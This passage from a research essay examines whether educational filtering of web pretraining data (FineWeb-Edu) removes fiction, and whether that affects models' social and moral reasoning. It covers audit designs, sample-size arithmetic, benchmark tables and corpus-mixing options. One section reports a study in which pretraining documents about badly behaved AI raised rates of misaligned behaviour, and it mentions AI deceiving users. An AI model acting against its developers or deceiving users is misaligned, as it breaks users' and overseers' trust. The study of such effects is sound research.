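
The simplest combination of the two schemes would ask a labeller four questions about a passage:

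- Who is deciding or has decided something?
- What else could they have done?
- Who else stands to gain or lose by it, or what promise or rule is at stake?
- Does the passage give any sign of why they chose as they did?

A passage would count as showing a moral choice if the labeller could answer the first three questions from the text, and a motive too if they could also answer the fourth. By this test, four of the five invented specimens in the section on the prompt contain a moral choice. The exception is the memoir, in which a patient asks whether he can still drive to Leeds. The results from *MoVa* suggest asking a labelling model all four questions in one prompt.

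The four questions leave out whether the person chose rightly, because people don't agree on that. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed strongly on what would benefit the person described (a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but only weakly on which action was preferable (about 0.32 to 0.36). A label that required a verdict would start with the same disagreement. Whether a choice is present should be easier to agree on, but nobody has tested the questions, and the one about alternatives will probably cause the most disagreement.

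Existing collections could help test a labelling model. *Scruples* (2020) contains 32,000 real-life anecdotes with a community's judgments about who was in the wrong, and *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) has 22,451 newer ones from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Nearly all of these should count as moral choices, so running the model on them would show how many it misses. The test is easy, though, because the writer announces the dilemma in the title.

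Moral content is harder to measure in children's stories and fables. *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories* (2022) includes 1,779 English stories with their morals separated out by hand, so that the remaining text implies the lesson without stating it. *MORABLES* (2025) pairs fables with possible morals, and its five annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.75 on a trial set of 20 fables, some deliberately ambiguous. That level of agreement is probably a realistic ceiling for judging the moral content of a story.

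### The missing measurement

With these parts, an audit of FineWeb-Edu would go roughly as follows.

1. Draw equal random samples of pages from FineWeb and from the text that passes at 2, 3 and 4 (raw scores of at least 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5). Use the same crawls in the same proportions throughout.
2. Mix the samples and hide where each page came from.
3. Label each page's format with the classifier from Wettig and colleagues, and rate passages from it with NarraBERT. Record the highest score on the page as well as the average, because a chapter with one hard decision in it has a low average.
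4. Have a language model answer the four questions about moral choice on longer extracts, and have people check a random selection of its answers in each sample, both positive and negative.
5. Compare the samples twice, once counting pages and once counting tokens.

Page and token counts can differ a lot. Suppose 2 pages in 100 are novel chapters of 5,000 tokens each and the other 98 average 800. Chapters are then 2% of the pages but 11% of the tokens. The token count is closer to what a model trains on, but the page count better shows what the classifier does.

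An equal sample from each cut is more efficient than one large sample of FineWeb, because only about 1% of pages pass at 4.

### How many pages it would take

The number of pages n needed to estimate a share p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d².

The share of creative writing after educational filtering, in the closest published count, is 1.3%. For a margin of 0.1 percentage points,

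n = 3.84 × 0.013 × 0.987 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 49,000.

Four samples of that size total about 197,000 pages. Taking 20 passages from each page would give NarraBERT about 4 million to rate. That is less than a third of the number it has already rated for NarraDolma, so a university group could easily do the work.

Testing only whether creative writing loses share would take far fewer pages. If its share fell from 1.9% to 1.2%, about 4,900 pages from each corpus would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

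Estimating a share of tokens requires sampling more pages than estimating a share of pages, because a few very long pages can dominate the token total. If stories vary in length about as much as other pages, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of page length divided by the mean. If c is 2, which is a guess, the 49,000 pages become about 246,000. The 1.3% is a share of tokens, so an audit would need the larger sample to match its precision, and a smaller sample would leave a wider margin of error.

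A sample of 49,000 pages would contain about 640 pages of creative writing. If half of those showed a moral choice, the margin of error on that estimate would be about 4 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large change in what the surviving fiction is about, but not a small one.

For moral choice across the whole corpus, the hand-checking matters more than the number of pages. Suppose 2% of pages show a moral choice, and the labelling model finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of all other pages. It would report 3.6%, and more than half of the pages it flagged would be mistakes. The true share can be recovered with

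true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate),

which gives 2% here. But the false-alarm rate has to come from people reading pages. If they checked 2,000 pages without a moral choice, their estimate of that rate would have a margin of about 0.6 points, and the final answer would be 2% give or take 0.8, however many hundreds of thousands of pages the model had labelled.

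The model's error rates also need to be checked separately in each corpus. FineWeb-Edu has fewer rants and forum arguments that the model could mislabel, so the false alarm rate might be 2% in FineWeb but only 1% in FineWeb-Edu. In that case, the reported share would be more than a quarter lower in FineWeb-Edu even if the true share were the same.

### Likely faults

Three sentences are often too few to show a choice. A novelist may have a character make a promise in one chapter and break it in another, and a three-sentence excerpt would probably include neither. This would affect every corpus, but literary fiction most, because it tends to spread its lesson out while the stories most like textbooks state theirs in a sentence or two. Short excerpts could therefore make the fiction that survives scoring look richer in moral choice than the fiction that doesn't. Labelling the same few hundred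 stories at three sentences, at 500 words and in full would show how much the result depends on length.

News could inflate the narrative scores. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* treats journalism as a normal place to find storytelling. A court report has people, conflict and events in order, so it is at least partly narrative by any of the definitions above. But if crime reports replaced the short stories in a corpus, the average conflict score could stay the same even though most of the text about how decisions feel to the person making them was gone. Reporting each feature separately for each format would show this loss, and the question about motive should exclude most of the crime reports.

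The labelling models might also share the scorer's biases, since the educational scores and the format labels both derive from Llama models. If these models all tend to mistake messy fan fiction for forum chatter, the audit would miss those stories in FineWeb, where most of them are. Because educational scoring removes those stories, the audit would then understate the loss of fiction. CHARM runs on a Llama model as well. Even the human labels for NarraDolma aren't entirely free of Llama's influence, since the labellers saw a short summary of each source page written by a small Llama model.

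Using Gemma or another unrelated model for the moral-choice label would reduce the risk, though models from different companies are trained on much of the same web text and may make the same mistakes. Having people read the pages without knowing their scores is the better safeguard, and it could also catch labelling errors, which are large compared with a margin of 0.1 points. When Wettig and colleagues changed the order of the categories and examples in their prompt, their largest model gave about 3% of pages a different format, even though its confidence on those pages had been high.

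## Training experiments with more or less narrative

Small models trained on text with high educational scores do better on exam questions than models trained on unfiltered text, but slightly worse on tests about everyday situations, including one about how people treat each other. The missing stories may not be the cause, because the filter also changes the training text in many other ways. In experiments that vary the kind of writing more directly, stories have small and mixed effects on scores on such tests.

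### The threshold tests of 2024

Hugging Face chose a minimum educational score of 3 for pages in FineWeb-Edu because higher thresholds raised results on knowledge tests but lowered them too much on HellaSwag, a test about everyday scenes. Penedo and colleagues compared thresholds by training models of 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens each and testing them on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The threshold of 3 had the best average score.

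A longer comparison, on 350 billion tokens, confirmed the gain at the chosen threshold. Scores rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

The team trained two models on different random samples of each version of the data and averaged their scores, which gives some protection against a lucky run. But only one of the eight tests, Social IQa, is mainly about how people treat each other. MMLU includes two categories on morality, but its overall score doesn't show their results separately.

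The team also measured how well the models predict unseen text from various sources. The measure is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(average of −log p),

where p is the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 22 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had 22 equally likely tokens to choose from, so lower is better.

| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Change |
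|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | 32.3 | 23.4 | −28% |
| Wikipedia, philosophy | 14.2 | 12.9 | −9% |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 | +8% |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| General web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 | +26% |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +39% |

The educational model did worse on books, though by much less than on Reddit or ordinary web pages. The books are almost certainly a mixture of fiction and nonfiction, so gains on nonfiction could hide losses on fiction. If half the text were nonfiction and the model predicted it 9% better, as it did the philosophy articles, its perplexity on the fiction would have to be about 29% worse to produce the published figure.

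Perplexity rose most on tweets in African American English, from 247 to 575. On tweets in English associated with white Americans, it rose from 99 to 192. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu would therefore probably predict dialogue in dialect badly, though tweets differ from novels in many ways.

### A two-point drop in social reasoning

Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.44 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens each. The table compares three of them: one trained on a random sample of their cleaned web corpus, one on the text with the highest FineWeb-Edu scores, and one on the text the DCLM filter rated highest. The share of creative writing in the DCLM selection was nearly three times that in the original corpus.

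| Test | What a model has to do | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 30.3 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| ARC, easy set | answer simpler school science questions | 62.2 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| ARC, hard set | answer harder ones | 34.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| OpenBookQA | combine a science fact with common knowledge | 44.0 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
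| CommonsenseQA | answer questions about ordinary objects and events | 59.0 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| WinoGrande | work out which person or thing a sentence refers to | 56.1 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| HellaSwag | pick how an everyday scene continues | 57.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| PIQA | pick the physical method that would work | 71.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| Social IQa | say why people act as they do, or how they will feel | 49.9 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
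| Average | | 51.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |

Educational filtering raised six of the nine scores and lowered three. Of these results, the drop on Social IQa comes closest to showing that the filter somewhat weakens a model's understanding of people. The filter that favours creative writing led to a higher score on the same test than no filter at all, which is consistent with that interpretation.

A drop of two points could easily be luck, though. The standard error of a score p on a test of n questions is

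√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

which comes to 1.6 points for a score near 50% on 1,000 questions. For the difference between two models it is about 2.2 points if their mistakes are unrelated. Because both models answer the same questions, the real figure is probably lower, but accidents of training add to it. The four-point rise on MMLU is much safer, since that test has about 14,000 questions and the same sum gives a standard error of about 0.6.

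Wettig and colleagues report a single score for each training mixture, with no repeat runs. They dropped a tenth test, BoolQ, because its results were erratic. The model trained on unfiltered text scored 63.8 on BoolQ and the DCLM model scored 54.4, a gap that would have greatly affected the averages.

Their other models make it even harder to connect the Social IQa score with fiction. For three of them, the team tuned the mix of formats in the training data to do well on MMLU, HellaSwag or both.

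| Training text | Creative writing | Personal blogs | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats tuned for both tests | 0.3% | 19.7% | 47.4 |
| Formats tuned for MMLU | 0.4% | 26.4% | 50.6 |
| Formats tuned for HellaSwag | 1.0% | 31.5% | 48.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 1.3% | 16.2% | 47.9 |
| Unfiltered | 1.9% | 22.9% | 49.9 |
| DCLM filter | 5.4% | 26.0% | 50.7 |

The first two mixtures have almost identical shares of creative writing, but their scores differ by 3.2 points. The mixture tuned for MMLU has about a fifth of the corpus's normal share of creative writing and scored higher than the unfiltered text. The share of blogs matches the scores a little better, since the two mixtures with the fewest blogs had the two lowest scores, but the one with the most blogs came fourth. Six models are too few to tell whether either pattern is due to chance.

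HellaSwag is also a poor measure of the effect of removing fiction, although its scenes are very short stories. When the team used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to pick pages within a mixture tuned by topic and format, the score rose from 56.0 to 62.5. That mixture was about 0.3% creative writing and about 20% tutorials. Many HellaSwag questions come from how-to guides, so the additional tutorials may well explain the gain.

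### How the filter chooses within a format

Wettig and colleagues also imitated the educational filter by matching the mix of topics and formats in its output but picking pages at random within each category, regardless of score. If 1.3% of the filter's output was creative writing, about 1.3% of the imitation's output was too.

The model trained on the imitation averaged 53.8, recovering 84% of the filter's gain over unfiltered text. Copying only the formats recovered 33% of the gain, and copying only the topics recovered 29%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the proportions of different kinds of page, and picking the highest-scoring pages within each kind added only 0.4 points.

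Yet that last step made the model much worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Perplexity on pages from the unfiltered corpus was 12.1 for the model trained on unfiltered text, 12.9 for the imitation and 14.7 for the real filter. Measured by the logarithm of perplexity, which training minimises, the changed mix of topics and formats accounts for about a third of the increase, and the selection of unusual pages within each category accounts for the rest.

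The surviving stories may therefore be unusual. They may tend to open with an explanation, since the classifier scores only the start of a page, or they may just be better edited. The perplexity figures cover all formats together, so the filter could also be selective about product pages and close to random about short stories. Counts by format and benchmark averages can't show which is true, so someone would have to read a few hundred of the surviving stories to find out.

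For the DCLM filter, the imitation recovered only 35% of the gain. Wettig and colleagues take this to mean that more of the filter's benefit comes from choosing the right pages within a category. The extra creative writing it lets in therefore can't alone explain its success.

### Models trained on one kind of writing

A more direct approach is to train a model on stories alone and test it. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Register Always Matters*. They trained one model on each main register, the linguists' term for a kind of writing defined by its situation and purpose, such as a recipe, a sermon or a news report. The text came from HPLT, a web corpus whose pages a classifier had already labelled by register. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, with some repetition where a register had too little text.

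They chose a version of the corpus with duplicates removed but little other cleaning, because cleaning rules might affect some registers more than others. They used the same nine tests as Wettig and colleagues, with no worked examples in the prompt, and averaged the scores across the tests.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb, all registers | 46.6 |
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5 |
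| HPLT, all registers | 45.7 |
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| Instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| Informational pages | 43.7 |
| Discussion forums | 43.1 |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2 |
| News alone | 41.8 |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8 |

The full HPLT mixture did better than any single register. Only pages that both instruct and inform, a combination of two registers, did better than the mixture. Narrative did slightly worse than instructions, description and opinion, and slightly better than informational pages, which include wikis.

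However, "narrative" here is mostly journalism. The category covers news, blogs and presumably fiction. HPLT has about 545 billion narrative tokens, 404 billion of them news, so roughly three quarters of the narrative model's text may have been news. The model trained on news alone scored 2.3 points lower than the narrative model. Either the blogs and stories in the remaining quarter are better training text than news, or any mixture is better than one type of text. Telling which is true would require a model trained on narrative without the news, which the team didn't include.

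Results on some individual tests are more favourable to stories than the average is. The narrative model was among the best on Social IQa and WinoGrande, two tests that often involve people, and barely beat guessing on the harder science questions. This is the best evidence from these experiments that narrative helps with social reasoning in particular. But the opinion model, trained on reviews, opinion blogs and religious sermons, also did well on both tests, so a model can learn about people from text that doesn't tell a story.

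Myntti and colleagues then trained models on mixtures. Their best model used equal parts of opinion, description, instructions and pages that both instruct and inform, and averaged 47.5. Adding narrative as an equal fifth part lowered the average to 47.2, mostly because of lower MMLU scores. This small drop could come from the narrative itself or from the one-fifth cut to each of the other parts that made room for it. Adding forum discussions as a sixth part lowered the average further, to 46.4.

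The poor score for lyrics and poems may reflect what the tests leave out. Myntti and colleagues point out that none of the nine tests measures anything a model would be expected to learn from poetry. The same objection applies to fiction, to a lesser degree, because becoming very good at suspense or at writing a convincing liar would not raise a model's score.

### Adding and removing books

Other studies have varied the books in the training data and found similar results on standard tests. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) compares Norwegian models trained on different additional material with a base model trained without it. Adding newspapers improved the average score by 6.37%, and adding nonfiction books improved it by 3.22%. Fiction was the only addition that lowered the score, by 1.40%, but the model trained with it excelled at producing varied text.

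In the Norwegian study, adding newspapers to a broad base of training data helped. The English study trained models on news alone and found it among the worst registers. Although the designs differ, these results are a good reason not to treat either ranking as a general rule about what a kind of writing is worth.

*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison using BERT, an older kind of model that learns by predicting hidden words. One version trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia plus a collection of novels. When tested on Wikipedia articles, the version without novels predicted 65% of the hidden words correctly and the version with novels 63%. This difference is expected, since the test matched the first version's training text exactly.

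But even in encyclopedia articles, the novels improved predictions for some words, including "you", "could" and words used to keep track of people through a passage. "You" is typical of conversation, and "could" often marks something a person was able to do or might have done. A text about a decision needs both words more than an encyclopedia does. A filter that removes mostly fiction would probably make predictions for these kinds of words worse, and the loss would hardly show in an average over all words.

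Removing books from training data also makes models worse at predicting books. *Stacked from One* (2026), which is mainly about helping models handle longer texts, compares training with and without Books3, a large collection of published books that was later taken offline after copyright complaints. Models trained without Books3 had higher perplexity. The paper attributes this to the books' well-structured writing and low noise, which could apply equally to histories and novels. It reports no tests of social or moral reasoning.

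Researchers can also interfere with what a trained model has learned. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components, to identify features in Gemma and Llama models that are active on narrative text. Switching these features off made the models' writing much less story-like. It also hurt performance on story completion and questions about narratives more than switching off random features did, without comparable harm on OpenBookQA.

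This makes it plausible that a model could be weak at stories and normal at science. But switching off a feature in a finished model is quite different from training on fewer stories. A model trained on a tenth as much fiction may develop nearly the same features from that smaller amount, or from news and anecdotes. The result also concerns understanding stories, and a model could follow a plot about betrayal well and still be just as likely to deceive its user.

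### Stories about AI and stories about people

The clearest evidence that pretraining text can change a model's behaviour comes from experiments with text about AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of discussion about AI. When they added more synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, the rate of misaligned behaviour (acting against what developers or users intend) fell from 45% to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

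Tice and colleagues propose that models pick up expectations about how AI systems behave and then act accordingly. If so, a story in which a computer admits its mistake to the engineers could affect a model's conduct directly. A story in which a brother admits that he kept the deeds to the house would affect it only if the model applied a lesson about people to itself, which the experiment doesn't test. The experiment also doesn't show that storytelling matters, since a plain report about a well-behaved AI might work just as well.

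The result does not necessarily count against educational filtering either. A filter that drops much of the web's fiction presumably drops much of its science fiction, including stories of machines turning on their makers. If those stories teach models to misbehave, removing them could be an improvement. But the filter may also drop stories about kind and honest robots while keeping factual articles about the dangers of AI. Which effect is larger depends on what the discarded pages contain, which a count by format can't show.

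### From fewer stories to worse judgement

Losing stories from training data could plausibly harm a model's social or moral competence. Keeping track of what each character wants, knows and is hiding helps a model predict the next line of a conversation in a novel, and a chapter on photosynthesis gives it no practice at this. For example, a man asked about property deeds will answer differently if he thinks his sister has seen them.

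Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) argues that this ability did not emerge automatically in the large models of the time, and suggests choosing training data differently as one remedy. It also notes that GPT-3 could already write stories whose emotional arcs were almost impossible to tell from those in human stories. Much has changed since 2022, but these findings show that a model can write stories fluently and still reason poorly about the people in them. Training on more fiction may not have been enough to fix that weakness.

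The filter used by Wettig and colleagues also seems to remove too little fiction and blog text to explain a two-point drop on Social IQa, unless that text was unusually valuable. In a run of 29 billion tokens, the filter removes about 0.2 billion tokens of creative writing and 1.9 billion of personal blogs, and adds 2 billion of professional nonfiction. Myntti and colleagues found that going from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens of pure narrative raised the Social IQa score by only about 3 points, though the two studies used different prompts and are hard to compare exactly.

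Myntti and colleagues saw very small gains on Social IQa from every register, so models of this size may be too weak for the test to detect much. A larger model might benefit more from subtle fiction, because it has the capacity to learn why a character's answer is evasive. But it would also be trained on more of every other kind of text, which might make the fiction matter less. The experiments on small models don't show which effect would be larger.

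A model may learn from exposition some of what it would have learned from stories. Educational filtering raised the share of the corpus about religion from 4.8% to 8.1% and the share about politics from 7.9% to 8.5%. Much of that text presumably discusses right and wrong openly. The FineWeb-Edu model was also better than the FineWeb model at predicting Wikipedia's philosophy articles. So a filtered corpus probably has fewer stories about broken promises, though it may have more essays on why breaking promises is wrong.

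How good a substitute those essays are depends on the task. If a question describes a broken promise and asks whether it was wrong, an essay should prepare a model about as well as a novel. Stories might help more when nobody uses the word "promise" and the model has to notice that one person was relying on another. Advice columns and forum arguments, which aren't fiction, also cover such cases, though the filter cuts the share of comment sections by about half. None of these experiments compares essays with stories, so they don't show whether either is enough by itself.

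Social IQa tests whether a model can predict people's motives and reactions, but not how it treats them. A model can predict that a lie will hurt someone and still tell it, and a skilled manipulator would score highly on the test. Even a reliable drop in scores would not show whether the model treats people worse.

### Later training and flat stories

A lack of fiction in pretraining is only one possible reason a chatbot writes dull stories. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks at the training that comes after pretraining. It uses four versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo: the base model and the versions after each of three further stages. In the first stage, the model imitates example answers. In the second, it learns which of two answers people prefer, and in the third, it earns rewards for answers that pass automatic checks.

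Each version continued the same human-written stories from several cut-off points. Most were professional fiction from *The New Yorker*, with smaller sets from a writing workshop and a public website. One measure was how unevenly a continuation moves between subjects. The team measured the change in meaning between each pair of neighbouring sentences, then divided the standard deviation of those changes by their average. A story that stays on a kitchen table for a page and then jumps to a funeral scores higher than one that moves in equal steps.

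The base model's continuations of the *New Yorker* stories were 8% less uneven than the human ones. The gap grew to 15% after the first stage of further training and to about 22% by the end. Conflict and surprise became less common, and neutral sentences became more common. The final model's style hardly varied with the kind of story it was continuing. All four versions share the same pretraining, so a shortage of novels in the pretraining data can't explain why the later versions are flatter than the base model.

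A shortage of fiction in pretraining could help explain the first 8%, which is over a third of the final gap. But a model might fall short of *New Yorker* writers for many reasons, and the study has no base model pretrained on more fiction for comparison. The team also prompted the base model and the first trained version differently, which may account for part of the difference between them. Li and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and jobs in machine-written stories to the second stage's preference data rather than to pretraining text.

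Later training could also hide a real effect. Two base models might differ in how well they understand embarrassment, but training both on thousands of examples of tactful answers might bring them to the same level. Tice and colleagues found that effects of pretraining persisted in weaker form after later training, so it is sensible to test models both before and after it.

### A direct test

The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* lists the effect of narrative in pretraining among the subjects that need investigation. An easy first step would be to test the models Hugging Face has released from its experiments. Anyone could compare the FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu versions on theory of mind and moral judgement, and look separately at their scores in the two morality categories of MMLU. This wouldn't isolate stories as the cause of any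 difference, but it would show whether the FineWeb-Edu models do worse.

Isolating stories would take new models that share 95% of their training text. The base could be a sample of FineWeb-Edu, with the remaining 5% coming from

- fiction about people
- exposition about ethics and psychology
- random web text
- more FineWeb-Edu.

In a run of 29 billion tokens, the 5% would be about 1.5 billion tokens, roughly four times the creative writing left after Wettig and colleagues' selection. Comparing fiction with exposition would show whether the storytelling matters or only the subject. Another version with stories about AI would measure their effect separately.

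Each version would need repeat runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two versions, when scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of s, the number of runs per version is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d².

If s is 1 point, which is a guess, detecting a one-point difference takes 16 runs of each version, and a two-point difference takes 4. One run in the Wettig experiments took 183 hours on an H100 processor. Running four versions 16 times each would take about 11,700 hours, roughly twice as many as Hugging Face used to score FineWeb with its classifier.

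## Corpus designs that keep more narrative

Adding text chosen by the DCLM filter is the best-tested way to get more fiction into a corpus built on FineWeb-Edu, and it seems to lower standard test scores little or not at all. Reserving a share of the corpus for stories would be more direct, but the only published quotas were designed for exam-style tests and leave less fiction than the filter alone. A builder could also lower the educational-score threshold, score pages for something other than teaching value, add books from other sources, or rewrite the pages that scored too low.

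### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the minimum score from 3 to 2 quadruples the corpus, but it adds pages of every kind, including product pages. No published count gives narrative's share at either score. The bell-curve estimate in the section on what survives puts creative writing at 1.2% of the stricter corpus and 1.5% of the looser one. In a training run of 350 billion tokens, that is 4.2 billion tokens of creative writing against 5.3 billion. Training on the larger corpus therefore gives the model only about a quarter more creative writing, unless the run is long enough to use up the smaller one.

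Even then, the builder can repeat the smaller corpus. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, filtered German web pages down to 28 billion tokens and trained a small model on them about seven times. It averaged 40.2 on six tests, against 34.8 for a model trained once on nearly 200 billion tokens of random German web text. Builders who follow this example have less reason to lower the threshold, and their models will be trained repeatedly on the same stories instead of on new ones.

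Emami Gohari and colleagues measured how the looser cut affects model performance. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each of several corpora, repeating each run with three random samples.

| Corpus | Tokens | Average on 11 tests |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 56.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 2 | 5.4 trillion | 57.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 3 | 1.3 trillion | 58.4 |
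| GneissWeb | 9.8 trillion | 58.4 |
| DCLM | 3.8 trillion | 61.4 |

The threshold of 2 keeps about half of the gain over FineWeb. Scores varied by less than 0.2 points between samples, so the one-point gap between the two thresholds is probably real.

GneissWeb, IBM's corpus, matches the stricter FineWeb-Edu with more than seven times as much text. To be included, a page needs a high rating from either of two classifiers. One is the DCLM filter. IBM trained the other on 200,000 good examples, 190,000 of them from Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles. The page must also either be easy to read, judged by the length of its sentences and the number of very short words, or break into tokens at an ordinary rate. The opening sentence of *A Tale of Two Cities* runs to about 120 words and would fail almost any readability test, but its words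 are common, so it would probably pass the token test.

The match is only partly due to the filter, because the team also deleted repeated passages, which raised the average by 1.4 points in a separate test. The team didn't count stories, but GneissWeb keeps 65% of FineWeb. Even if its filter kept stories at only half the overall rate, halving their share of the corpus, about a third of them would remain, compared with an estimated 5.6% at FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3.

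### Quotas by format

A format quota sets in advance how much text each kind of page will supply, so the classifier's scores only determine which pages of that kind are included. Wettig and colleagues set quotas for all 576 combinations of their topics and formats, then took the highest-scoring pages in each. A page could therefore be included with a score too low for a page of another kind. The quotas raised the average on nine tests from 54.2 to 56.2 with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and from 55.1 to 56.1 with the DCLM filter.

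The team chose the quotas by experiment. For each set of categories, they trained 512 tiny models on different random mixtures and recorded how well each one predicted the right answers to MMLU and HellaSwag questions. They fitted a statistical model to these results to predict how any mixture would perform, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted score. They capped each category at 6.5 times its original share. Training the 512 models took about 360 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as one full-sized run.

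This procedure gives a format space only if it helps with those two tests. Tutorials made up 20.3% of the text and academic writing 16.9%. Professional nonfiction, which includes memoir, made up 4.5%, and creative writing made up 0.3%, less than a quarter of its share under the plain filter.

Personal writing fared better because of the topic quotas. Social life got 5.1%, against 1.3% under the plain filter. The design multiplies the quotas for topic and format, so personal blogs about social life should make up

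19.7% × 5.1% ≈ 1.0%

of the text. The same multiplication gives about 0.2% for the plain filter, if topic and format are independent there too. Quotas tuned for exam questions and everyday scenes would thus bring back the blogger's quarrel with her sister while removing most of the short stories. The resulting model also scored 1.5 points higher on Social IQa than the one trained with the plain filter, though a gap that small could be luck.

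Quotas protect narrative only if the corpus designers choose to protect it. Protecting creative writing would take very little space. In the team's selection of 30 billion tokens, keeping creative writing at its original 1.9% would mean taking the best-scoring 15% of it instead of 10%, which adds 0.18 billion tokens and displaces 0.6% of the selection. On the bell-curve estimate, this equals lowering the threshold for stories by just under a quarter of a point. The change would hardly affect test scores. Keeping personal blogs at their original share would displace 6.7% of the selection, which might have a noticeable effect.

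The builder could set such a quota much higher, up to about 12.7% of the selection, but that would require taking all the creative writing in the 200 billion tokens, including every song lyric.

Filling the quota by educational score would still favour stories that open with an explanation. The builder could pick stories at random instead, since picking at random within every category reduced performance by only 0.4 points on average in the team's experiments. A basic check for garbled text would be sensible, because a short story picked at random from the web may be half advertisements.

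The builder could also run the same search with a different target, looking for the mixture of fiction, blogs, memoir and other text that trains a model to best predict unseen stories or the answers to questions about people's motives. Wettig and colleagues warn that their predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models, so a hand-set quota for stories might work just as well.

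A corpus can also meet a format quota with pages that contain little narrative, because pages within a format differ so much. Johnson and colleagues make the same objection to decisions about whole sources, such as how much Reddit to include. A quota based on their classifier's scores for viewpoint or conflict would be more precise, but the builder would have to run another model over the corpus.

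### Mixing two filters

Creative writing's share was 1.3% under the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 5.4% under the DCLM filter. If a fraction w of the training text comes from the DCLM selection, creative writing's share is

share = 1.3% × (1 − w) + 5.4% × w.

In a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM text (w = 0.4), the share is 0.78% + 2.16%, or about 2.9%. Matching the unfiltered share of 1.9% takes a w of 0.6 ÷ 4.1, or about 15% DCLM text. Matching the unfiltered shares of other kinds of personal and social writing takes much more DCLM text.

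| Category | Unfiltered | 60/40 mixture | DCLM text needed to restore the unfiltered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 2.9% | 15% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 7.6% | 49% |
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 20.1% | 68% |
| Social life (topic) | 4.8% | 2.5% | impossible |
| Nonfiction writing, including memoir | 6.6% | 12.6% | none |

Pages about social life can't be restored because they make up only 4.4% of the DCLM selection itself. Both filters raise the share of nonfiction, so it doesn't need restoring.

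These figures assume the top-15% cuts that Wettig and colleagues used, so the shares in the published corpora will differ somewhat. They also assume little overlap between the two selections. Overlap doesn't change the shares if a training run draws from each selection separately, because the model just sees some pages twice. But if the builder merges the selections and removes duplicates, each shared page counts once, and the shares shift by an amount that depends on which pages overlap.

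Hugging Face has released a model trained on such a mixture. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose English web text came from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. To choose the proportions, the team trained test models on 350 billion tokens of each corpus alone and of two mixtures. The six published scores average 51.6 for FineWeb-Edu, 51.5 for DCLM, and 52.0 for the mixture with 60% FineWeb-Edu. Compared with FineWeb-Edu alone, that mixture scored 1.5 points lower on school science questions and about 2 points higher on everyday scenes and common sense.

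Reversing the proportions, with 60% DCLM, gave an average just under 51, lower than either corpus alone. This is hard to explain unless chance can move these averages by half a point or more, so the half-point advantage of the chosen mixture is doubtful too. Still, the results show no overall harm from adding 40% DCLM text. It might even help, since DCLM beat FineWeb-Edu by three points in IBM's tests.

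Ben Allal and colleagues picked the mixture for its scores and don't report how much fiction it contains. Across SmolLM2's whole training, the share is probably below 2.9%, because the 11 trillion tokens also include code and mathematics. FineWeb-Edu is also smaller than DCLM, so a run that used 5 trillion tokens of web text in these proportions would go through FineWeb-Edu 2.3 times but use only about half of DCLM. The model would train on a sea story from FineWeb-Edu two or three times, and on most of the DCLM stories once or never.

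Combining both corpora in full gives 5.1 trillion tokens, three quarters of them from DCLM. On the same assumptions, about 4.4% of the result is creative writing. Zyda-2, which has 5 trillion tokens, comes close to this. According to Emami Gohari and colleagues, its makers combined FineWeb-Edu and DCLM with two other collections, removed duplicates across them, and applied a further quality filter. It is unknown how that last filter affected the stories.

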